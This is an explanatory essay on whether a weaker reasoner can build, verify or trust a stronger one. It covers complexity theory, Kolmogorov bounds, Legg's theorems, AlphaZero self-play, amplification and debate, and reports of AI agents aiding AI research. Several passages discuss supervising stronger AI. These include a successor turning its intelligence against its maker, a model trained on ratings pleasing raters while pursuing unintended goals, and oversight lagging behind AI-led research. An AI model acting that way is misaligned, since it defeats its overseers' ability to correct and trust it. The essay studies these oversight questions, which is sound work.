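# Can a weaker reasoner build, verify or trust a stronger one?

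## What the claim says, and what "weaker" and "stronger" can mean

Whether a reasoning system can produce, check or safely rely on a more capable one is a question for logic, computer science and, since the arrival of capable AI, engineering. An older version of the question led to John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata, published in 1966. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the puzzle, machines seem able to make only machines simpler than themselves, while living things replicate and evolve into more complex forms.

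A popular answer is no, and it takes several forms. In a November 2026 lecture reported in Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton asked how a relatively unintelligent human could supervise a far more intelligent system. He compared this to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and added that nature has few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a claim about building rather than supervising. He argued that civilization as a whole may produce superhuman AI, but that those AIs will be no more able to develop something greater than themselves than any individual human is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, quotes the passage in order to argue against it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).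 The boldest form is that an agent that could produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as that agent (Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*).

Hinton's remark is about supervision and allows for exceptions. Chollet's is about a builder working alone, and the argument in Yampolskiy's survey covers every builder. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the other two.

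### Building, verifying and trusting

To build a stronger system is to create it by design, search or training. The builder succeeds if the result is stronger, whether or not the builder knows it. To verify is to establish, with the means one has, that an answer is right or that a system has some property. To trust is to act on an answer without having checked it. A programmer may write a chess program that beats her, be unable to say why its moves are good, and still follow its advice in a game.

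*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, separates building a stronger reasoner from trusting one. It discusses an agent that makes a more intelligent successor to help with its goals. The first agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to make, but the successor has all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent. The survey assumes that the first agent can build the successor. The difficulty is making one that will not use its intelligence against its maker, and Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs, makes this harder.

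Other arguments conflate the activities. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proves a theorem about idealized agents that only list what they know. Roughly, if agent A knows the code of agent B, and also knows that everything B knows is true, then A ranks above B on a scale that Alexander defines. Alexander then argues that a designer would know both things about its creation, and takes the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The second assumption is weak, because a designer may try hard to make a system that believes only truths without knowing whether the effort succeeded. The theorem therefore limits only designers that already trust their creation completely.

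### Four scales of strength

"Stronger" needs a scale, and the literature uses at least four: computing power, provable theorems, description length and task performance.

Computing power is the number of steps a system can take and the amount of memory it can use. Complexity theory studies the resources needed to solve problems, including how fast the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For example, schoolbook multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. Trying every string of *n* zeros and ones takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, likens the gaps that matter in complexity theory to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

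P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. "Do these two numbers have a common factor?" is in P because Euclid's method of repeated remainders answers it in few steps. By the bound in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, two 100-digit numbers need at most 500 divisions. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a solution that one can check in polynomial time, even if it is hard to find. Sudoku, on grids of growing size, is an example. Anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid, but nobody has found a polynomial-time method that completes any partly filled grid or shows that it has no solution. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved that NP is larger, but Aaronson notes that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that it is.

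PSPACE is the class of problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game on an *n*-by-*n* board where the players take turns filling squares and never empty one. A machine can find out by playing through every possible game. This may take exponentially long, but the machine only has to store one game at a time because it can reuse the same memory for each.

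An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers any question of a particular kind in a single step. Suppose a slow machine has an oracle for the question "does this partly filled Sudoku grid still have a solution?" The machine can try digits one cell at a time, asking after each, and complete a 9-by-9 grid with at most 729 questions. Theorists use oracles to model help that can be used but not inspected, including human judgement.

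Ranking reasoners by the theorems they can prove gives a different order. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference stated precisely enough for a machine to apply them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers with axioms such as *x* + 0 = *x*. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, another axiom is *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*), where S(*x*) means the number after *x*. The two axioms give the short proof 1 + 1 = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2.

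A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, because the other axioms prove that 0 ≠ 1. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stricter condition. A theory whose only axiom is "7 is even" is consistent, because it has no other axioms to contradict that one, but it is unsound because the axiom is false.

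One theory is stronger than another if it proves everything the other proves and something more. Peano arithmetic is stronger than the same theory without its induction axioms, because both prove that 2 + 2 = 4 but only the full theory proves that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all numbers. Often two theories each prove something the other does not, so neither is stronger. Alexander avoids this problem by ranking agents with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. An agent's rank is the smallest ordinal above every ordinal for which the agent knows a valid code. But an agent with a higher rank need not know everything that a lower-ranked agent knows. Alexander concedes that true intelligence is probably not a total ordering anyway, and compares the measure to an IQ score.

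Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does what the system does, however much time and memory the program needs. A million zeros have a very short description, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. This is the scale closest to von Neumann's puzzle. He proposed a critical size below which automata can make only simpler automata and above which they can make more complex ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* restates that size as the minimum description length of a self-reproducing automaton. Writers easily slip from this scale to others. For example, Yampolskiy says the fundamental open problem is whether a system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system", which assumes that a more capable system must be more complex.

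Task performance is a score on an agreed set of tasks, such as chess games or exam questions. Most experiments with AI models use this measure. The result depends entirely on which tasks are chosen, and Yampolskiy asks how one would compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker.

Description length and provable theorems can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system stores a million correct multiplications of random hundred-digit numbers and proves nothing else. Because the numbers are random, its description almost certainly runs to about 200 million digits. A second system lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another, which takes a few pages of code. The first system is far stronger by description length, but the second proves every multiplication the first one stores and infinitely many other things.

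Something similar happens among people. MIRI cites the chess game in which Garry Kasparov played thousands of people coordinated in an online forum and led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, although his was the weaker side if brain matter is a crude stand-in for computing power. So "the weaker cannot build the stronger" has no definite meaning until someone names the scale, and an argument that starts on one scale and ends on another needs another premise to connect them.

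### An answer and the reasoner that gave it

"Verify" can also apply to either an answer or the reasoner that produced it. Yampolskiy (2016) defines a verifier in mathematics as an agent that checks a proof step by step, starting from the axioms. Such a verifier checks one answer at a time and needs no information about its author, just as someone can check a finished Sudoku grid without knowing who filled it in.

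To certify a reasoner is to establish, before relying on it, that it has a stated property, such as never giving a wrong answer of a certain kind, even to questions nobody has asked yet. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines certification exactly for one such property, general intelligence. A certifier is a function that takes the description of any agent in a class and returns 1 or 0. It is sound and complete if it returns 1 for exactly those agents that have the property. The definition keeps the same form if "safe" or "truthful" replaces "generally intelligent".

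Being able to check individual answers does not imply being able to certify their source, or the reverse. The next answer may be wrong even after a thousand have been verified, and a weak checker may be able to confirm every answer it needs from a source it could never certify. Certification is essential when answers arrive faster than anyone can check them, or when there is no way to check them.

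### Three readings of "cannot"

Suppose now that the verb, the scale and the object are all fixed. "A weaker system cannot certify a stronger one" still has three readings:

- No weaker system can ever certify any stronger system.
- No single method works for every stronger system.
- This method fails in this case.

A single success refutes the first reading but doesn't affect the second. The third reading is proved by a single failure, which is at best slight evidence for the others. Much of the confusion about the claim comes from people proving one reading and then saying they have proved another.

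The impossibility theorems in this area nearly always support the second reading. The usual source is Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reaches a similar result with a concrete family of systems. Each system pursues one goal while it simulates some computation in the background, and switches to another goal if the computation ever halts. A certifier that always finished and always gave the right verdict on such systems would tell us which computations halt, and Alan Turing showed that no program can do that. The paper notes that this result does not cover procedures that may abstain or more restricted classes of system. The theorem applies to every computable certifier, including those far stronger than the systems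 they examine, so it does not depend on the certifier being weaker.

It is easy to confuse these readings, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) does in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper argues that no algorithm can certify every general AI, and that none can decide in every case whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. It grants that one fixed system, at one moment, may be verifiable, but concludes that only a narrow AI can be certified to stay safe. That does not follow, because there might be a proof, specific to one self-modifying system, that all its later versions remain safe. In Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, Yampolskiy makes a similar leap. He starts from Rice's theorem, which is about arbitrary programs, and draws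 a conclusion about what we could not tell about one piece of superintelligent code sent by aliens. We may well be unable to tell these things about the alien code, but Rice's theorem does not prove that.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from the failure of one method that humans cannot supervise stronger systems. According to Field's report, Hinton and Paul Christiano call training on human ratings a temporary band-aid, because a system that gives answers people like may still pursue goals that nobody intended. This is a serious objection to that method, but it supports the broader conclusion only if there is some reason to think that every other method has the same defect.

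With verb, scale and reading in place, the popular claim comes apart into statements that one can test separately:

- No program can output a program with a longer shortest description than its own.
- No designer can make a system that outperforms the designer at a given task.
- Many calls to a weak system never add up to an answer that lies beyond a single call.
- A strong model that learns from a weaker supervisor's labels never outperforms the supervisor (if it does, researchers speak of weak-to-strong generalization).
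- A polynomial-time checker can confirm only answers that it could also have found in polynomial time.
- A weak judge gains nothing from debate, in which two strong systems argue for opposite answers.
- No weaker system can certify any stronger one.
- No method certifies every system in a general class correctly.
- No consistent theory can prove the soundness of a theory at least as strong as itself.
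- An agent that demands proof of safety can never approve a successor that reasons with the same theory or a stronger one.
- Without a proof, a weaker reasoner never has good grounds for relying on a stronger one.

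## Can a designer build something more capable than itself?

The idea that a product cannot exceed its maker is much older than computers. In the Third Meditation (1641), René Descartes wrote that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself, because otherwise something would come from nothing. In 1843 Ada Lovelace made a related remark about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The engine, she wrote, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Together the two remarks suggest an argument:

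- The total cause of a thing has at least as much of any quality as the thing has.
- Capability is such a quality.
- The designer is the total cause of a machine and of everything it does.
- So no machine is more capable than its designer.

The argument from design rests on a similar intuition. In 1802 William Paley wrote that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker, and that living things, which are more intricate than watches, must have a far greater maker. David Hume had already answered this in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). He wrote that people who admire a fine ship imagine a brilliant carpenter, and are surprised to meet a dull workman who copies methods that many generations had improved by trial and error. None of those builders needed to be capable of designing the ship alone.

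Descartes would not have accepted the premise about capability. He recognized only a few degrees of "reality". A property has less of it than a finite thing, and a finite thing has less than God. A chess program and its programmer are both finite, so his principle does not determine which of them plays better chess. People also often make things that outperform them, such as cranes that lift more than their builders can. Anyone who thinks intelligence differs from strength in this respect needs a separate reason.

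The claim that the designer is the total cause is weaker still. Descartes's critics objected that flies and plants arise from sun, rain and earth, which are not alive. He answered that if animals have some perfection that sun, rain and earth lack, then these are not the animals' total cause. This answer preserves the principle, but it also allows a machine to surpass its designer. A program's behaviour may depend on data, opponents, chance events and billions of steps of computation, none of which the designer supplies personally.

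Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) that machines often surprised him. He attributed the view that they cannot surprise us to the assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move, even though the rules determine it. People can also order a machine to learn without knowing what it will learn. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, quotes Turing's estimate that sixty people each writing a thousand digits of program a day might finish an intelligent machine in fifty years. Turing preferred to program something like a child's mind and educate it, which Hall estimates would take less than 1% of the effort. Turing expected the machine's teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

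### Variation and selection

Chess was a natural test because the better player usually wins and nobody can dispute the result. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) acknowledged that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". Two years later the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, posed the question in the title of a paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?"

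Ashby argued that a machine could become more capable than its designer. A designer who specifies every response gets back only what he put in, but he can also give a game-playing machine a source of random variation and a rule that keeps the variations that win. The machine's strategy then comes partly from chance and partly from the results of its games, much as natural selection produces animals that nobody designed. In 1956 Ashby extended the idea to an "intelligence amplifier". He treated problem solving as selecting a good answer from many possible ones, and proposed that a person could supply the criterion and leave the much larger selection to a machine, just as a crane driver supplies a small signal and the engine supplies the power.

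Selection can require too many trials to be practical. Suppose a solution consists of 1,000 on-off switches, and a test shows only whether all of them are right. Blind search needs about 2⁹⁹⁹ trials on average, far more than any computer could run. If the test instead shows how many switches are right, flipping them one at a time finds the solution in about 1,000 trials. Selection is therefore powerful only when the test can detect partial success.

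Designers have been able to build systems that outperform them at specific tasks since at least 1959, when Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a checkers program could learn, within eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote it. A year later Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote more generally that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" (quoted in course slides from Rose-Hulman).

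Von Neumann asked about complexity rather than skill, and he answered with a design. One part of his machine, the constructor, reads a description and builds whatever it describes. Another part copies descriptions, and a controller runs the two in turn and puts the copied description into the new machine. If the description covers the whole machine, the result is a complete replica that can also reproduce. If someone adds the plan of an extra device to the description, the machine's offspring have that device as well as everything the parent had, and they pass it on. A machine below von Neumann's critical size cannot do this because it is too simple to read and copy descriptions.

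Even above that size, the longer description needs a source. It can come from an engineer or from random copying errors. Most of these errors do harm, but selection keeps the few that help.

### What description length forbids

Kolmogorov complexity makes that condition exact. K(*x*) is the complexity of a string *x*, measured in a programming language in which every program marks its own end. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that switching languages changes K(*x*) by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*.

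Suppose a program runs on some input, halts and leaves an output. Then

K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant. To see why, write down the shortest description of the program, followed by the shortest description of the input. In front of both put a fixed instruction: "decode these two and run the first on the second." The whole text is a program for the output, so the shortest program for the output cannot be longer. The constant is the length of the fixed instruction.

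The bound means that a system cannot gain description length from nothing. A 1,000-bit program that receives no input cannot print a typical record of a million coin tosses, because nearly all such records have a complexity close to a million bits. A program of the same length could print one by copying the results of real tosses, but those results would be its input. The popular claim that no program can output a program more complex than itself is therefore nearly right for programs without input. The output can be more complex than its source, but only by up to the constant.

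The bound does not limit skill. A chess program that fits on a few pages can play perfectly by searching every possible game to its end, then picking a move that leads to the best result it can force. It is impractical only because it would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe.

Selection works in the same way. "The first program, in alphabetical order, that passes this test within a million steps" is a short description of a program that may be very hard to find. If the test is short, the description is short too, even if the program is very good and its own code is much longer. A designer who can state a test has therefore already supplied enough description length to specify the program, and finding it takes only computation.

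### Self-play

A program can find a strategy that nobody gave it and that its author may never have noticed, as a small game shows. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. A program starts with random moves and plays against itself. For each pile size, it records how often the player to move went on to win, and it gradually shifts toward moves that leave its opponent a pile with a bad record. The player to move wins immediately from a pile of one or two, but loses from three, because every move leaves one or two. Once the records reflect this, four and five become wins, since the player can leave three, and six becomes a loss. The program ends up leaving a multiple of three whenever it can.

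AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, applies the idea to games with far too many positions to list. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The program then searches ahead from the position, using these numbers to decide which sequences of moves to explore, and the search usually picks a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the result of each game, which the rules determine. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from.

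David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero, starting from random play, overtook Stockfish, a chess program that no human could beat, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Its designers could not have taught it to play at that level by example, because none of them played that well.

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to illustrate a puzzle in information theory. AlphaZero learned without human games, and its rules and learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the trained network is large and plays at a superhuman level. By the bound, the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most that of the rules, the algorithm and any random numbers used in training, plus a constant. Yet the network clearly learned a lot. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer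 with limited computing power. Their measure, epiplexity, is roughly the structure such an observer can extract from data, and computation can increase it. An observer with unlimited time could derive the network from the rules and so gains nothing by receiving it, while any other observer gains a great deal. They warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on a particular task.

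Self-play works well in chess partly because the rules determine the result of every finished game, automatically and without error. Most tasks have no such check, and a program that learns from its own evaluations can become very good at scoring well on them without necessarily getting better at the task.

### Improvement without limit

A more cautious objection is that, even if all this is true, a machine could not keep improving itself indefinitely. Hall reports that many AI researchers called the belief that it could the "bootstrap fallacy", mainly because earlier programs had stalled. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which looked for new concepts and better rules of thumb, made good progress at first and then stopped. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, reached a similar limit. Another argument is that any fast learner must have strong built-in assumptions,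 which help with some problems and hinder with others, so no efficient learner is fully general. Hall adds that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it.

These are good reasons to think that some builders can't make anything more capable than themselves, but evolution is a serious counterexample to the claim that none can. Evolution is also a search that builds on its own earlier results, so the reasoning that explains Eurisko's failure implies that it should have stalled at single-celled life. Instead it produced human beings without a designer's intelligence. Hall infers that some mechanism keeps shrinking the search as complexity grows, and admits that nobody fully understands how this works.

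Hall finds the argument from science most compelling. An individual scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but the scientific community has no obvious ceiling, and anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them. This also weakens Chollet's argument that civilization can produce superhuman AI while no single AI can go further. Civilization's advantage over one person comes largely from numbers, time and written records, and machines can have all three. The analogy does not show whether progress in such a community would speed up or slow down.

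### The version that holds

However, in one sense a simple designer cannot produce a very powerful reasoner. Legg (2006) proved this for programs that predict sequences of zeros and ones, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Legg's predictors read any finite string of digits, always halt, and guess the next digit, with no limit on time or memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

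Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and continues with zeros forever. But for every predictor there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. To construct it, ask the predictor for its first guess and write down the opposite digit. Then show it that digit, ask for the next guess, and again write the opposite. If the predictor always guesses 0, this gives 1111… If it starts with 0 and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw, the result is 101010…

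The program that generates this hostile sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that flip its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor is *n*-general if it learns every sequence of complexity at most *n*. An *n*-general predictor never learns its own hostile sequence, so that sequence's complexity must be above *n*. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be above *n* minus a constant. This means very general predictors must be complex, even with unlimited time and memory.

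Together with the bound on description length, the theorem implies that a designer program with complexity well below *n* and no input cannot output an *n*-general predictor. Real designers are in a better position because human brains have trillions of connections, and designers can train a model on a large part of the internet, including text they did not write.

The demand for full generality is also extreme. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program computes the first *k* digits in fewer than 2ᵏ steps, for all large enough *k*. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor. But the short predictor itself needs exponential time, and Legg notes that analogous limits hold for complexity measures that count time. The theorem therefore rules out a simple algorithm for everything, but not a system that surpasses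 its designer in chess, engineering or science.

Legg's other theorem is about proof. Take any consistent formal theory that can express the statement "*p* is *n*-general". Beyond some value of *n*, the theory cannot prove this statement about any predictor, although *n*-general predictors exist for every *n*. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Write a program that lists all the theory's proofs and stops at the first one that shows some predictor to be *n*-general. It then outputs that predictor.
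2. This search program is short. It contains the theory's axioms and rules, which have a fixed length, and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write.
3. If it ever stops, the predictor it outputs has a complexity of at most about log₂ *n* plus a constant.
4. But an *n*-general predictor has a complexity of at least *n* minus a constant. For large *n* this contradicts step 3, so the search never stops and no such proof exists.

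Step 4 assumes that the theory proves only true statements of this kind. Assuming that the theory is consistent is enough if it can also prove Legg's theorem about complexity. For reasonable choices of theory and programming language, Legg estimates that the critical *n* is on the order of 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Legg's result is stricter, because past the threshold a fixed theory cannot prove that any predictor is *n*-general. One could add the statement "this predictor is *n*-general" as a new axiom, but would then need some other reason to believe it.

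Legg constructs an *n*-general predictor from *n* and the number of programs of length *n* or less that produce infinite sequences. No general method can compute that number, but it is smaller than 2ⁿ⁺¹, so a designer can write one program for each possible value and prove that at least one of them is *n*-general. For large *n*, nobody working in the same theory can prove which one it is.

Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Designs for self-improving programs have also moved toward experiment. The Gödel machine was designed to change its own code only after proving that the change was useful, while the later Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on tasks.

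### AI systems that help to build AI

AI companies also build their models by experiment, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now do part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work also mattered. Between August and October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

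OpenAI cautions that the success rate may have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks to hand over, so the agents may not have improved by as much. The figures also do not describe an AI that builds its successor alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

The source of the ideas matters more to the old argument than the success rates do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed by OpenAI said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from data. The same researchers complained about the agents'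 judgement, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

Anthropic, a rival company, reports a similar trend by a different measure. It estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the estimate came from Claude itself.

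METR, an outside evaluation group, spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, AI systems most likely already make a real contribution to building systems stronger than themselves, working with people and mostly on tasks with clear criteria for success.

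All of these numbers depend on a person or test that can tell success from failure, which becomes harder as the work improves. OpenAI released AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October, and The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in METR's own tests that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A high success rate on finished tasks also does not show that the model that completed them is trustworthy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the share of research that AI performs and the quality of human oversight of AI agents as separate quantities, so a company could report rapid growth in AI-led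 research without any improvement in oversight.

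## Combining many weak steps into strong reasoning

Search, data and experiment can take a designer past the limits of his own ability. Amplification uses a different resource, which is more copies of the same reasoner. It makes a more capable system out of many calls to a weaker one:

1. The weak reasoner receives a question that is too hard for it and writes down easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the same reasoner answer the subquestions. A copy that finds its part too hard splits it again.
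3. The reasoner combines the answers into an answer to the original question.

Suppose someone has a few minutes to find out how often the name Anna occurs in a 512-page novel. She gives half the book to each of two copies of herself and adds the two numbers they return. The copies do the same with their halves, and after nine rounds of halving, each of the last copies has a single page to read. The job takes 512 readers and 511 adders, none of whom reads more than a page or does more than one sum.

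Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a research organisation that studied such schemes, proposes a more ambitious thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. If the copies have 100 assistants each, and those assistants have 100 more each, you can draw on about a million people and 126 working years in your fifteen minutes. Factored cognition is the general name for reasoning made up of many small, mostly independent tasks.

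### Folding the tree into a model

Running a tree of a million people for every question would take too much work. Paul Christiano's scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, avoids most of this work through distillation, which means training a model to directly give the answers that a slower system produces. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* summarizes the scheme as repeatedly replacing the model *A* with Distill(Amplify(*H*, *A*)), where *H* is a human who can call on many copies of *A*.

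In the first round *A* is useless, so the human answers the easy questions alone. *A* learns to imitate those answers. In the next round the human can split a slightly harder question into easy ones and pass them to *A*, which then learns to answer the harder question directly. After *n* rounds *A* approximates a tree with about *n* levels, although each round runs only one level.

The summary compares this with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, where search is the amplification and training is the distillation. In Go, the rules determine who won. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, stress that their method has no such outside objective. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human splits questions and combines the replies.

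If distillation lost nothing and the rounds never ended, the model would answer like a person who could consult a perfect imitation of herself, which could consult another such imitation, and so on. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) matches the power of amplification to PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. It models the human as a polynomial-time algorithm and lets the depth of the tree grow polynomially with the size of the question. For example, in the earlier game where two players fill an *n*-by-*n* board, a player can force a win if some move leaves the opponent unable to force one. So each person in the tree asks one copy per legal move whether the opponent can win from there, and says yes if any copy says no. The tree is at most *n*² levels deep, but may contain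 exponentially many people. A machine with polynomial memory can still simulate the whole tree one branch at a time, so the tree cannot solve problems outside PSPACE.

Many weak calls together can therefore have more computing power than one, contrary to a popular claim. The example of the novel shows this for a person with a few minutes, and PSPACE indicates how far the gain might go. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though almost everyone in the field believes it is. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

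On other scales the tree gains little or nothing. To describe HCH, you only need to describe the person and add a short rule for connecting the copies, so its description length is barely greater than the person's. If every copy accepts only what Peano arithmetic proves, and combines answers only by the same rules, the tree can't prove any theorem that Peano arithmetic can't.

### Experiments with people and models

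Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five puzzles with exact answers. In one, the model is given a table that shuffles the numbers from 1 to 64 and has to find where a given number ends up after, say, 40 shuffles. This can be split into finding where the number ends up after 20 shuffles, and then finding where the resulting number goes after another 20. In other puzzles, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network or the value of a variable in a chain of assignments.

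The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It called the source of the splits between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable even though the model learns from a system that contains the model. The paper acknowledges that the experiment gives no evidence that people can split real questions, because a hand-written algorithm took the human's place. The algorithm also received correct answers whenever it looked up a basic fact.

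From September to November 2018, Ought ran a programming relay in which human players each spent ten minutes on a puzzle and then handed the code and notes to someone new. The teams solved some puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone. Some players spent most of their ten minutes reading what others had written. Players made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step that made sense by itself.

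A later experiment tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review, make a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, and support the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgments, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% with one layer of evidence and 69% with two.

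These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the experimenters chose the cut-off for accepting a step separately for each depth, after seeing the data. With another reasonable cut-off, accuracy at two layers was 59%. Ought acknowledges that the results do not show a significant difference between one layer and two.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gained more from splitting. EleutherAI, a research group, gave it nested arithmetic problems. At the lowest level of nesting, the model got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. At the third level, the figures were 17% and 2%. Splitting helped at every depth, but the stepwise method's accuracy fell by roughly half with each further level.

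By 2025 much longer chains were possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Their version had 20 discs and took 1,048,575 moves. The system called a model several times for each move, chose the move by vote, and finished without a mistake. The prompts included a rule for choosing the next move, so the result doesn't show that the models could have found a plan themselves.

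### Does every hard question split?

Some hard questions do not split into manageable parts. No tree of polynomial depth can solve a problem outside PSPACE, and no computable tree of any size can decide which programs halt. A more useful premise covers only questions that some feasible reasoner could answer. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* states the assumption that the scheme seems to need, which is that there is a threshold of general ability above which a person with enough time, memory and equally able assistants can eventually solve anything that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, and that at least some human experts are above it. This threshold resembles von Neumann's critical size for machines that build more complex machines, but nobody has proved the assumption.

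The main objection is that some insights require one person to hold a lot of knowledge in mind at once. Ought's example of a question too hard to answer in fifteen minutes is what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. A physicist spends years learning the concepts needed to understand this. Someone with fifteen minutes cannot learn them, and may not be able to use a colleague's summary either, because the summary contains the same concepts. They also cannot easily ask the right subquestions, since choosing them takes some of the understanding they lack.

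Engineers have a similar complaint about splitting up work. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they do it by explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. A problem with a laser may be easiest to fix in the software, and only someone who understands both will notice. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each work a tenth as long could easily ruin the project.

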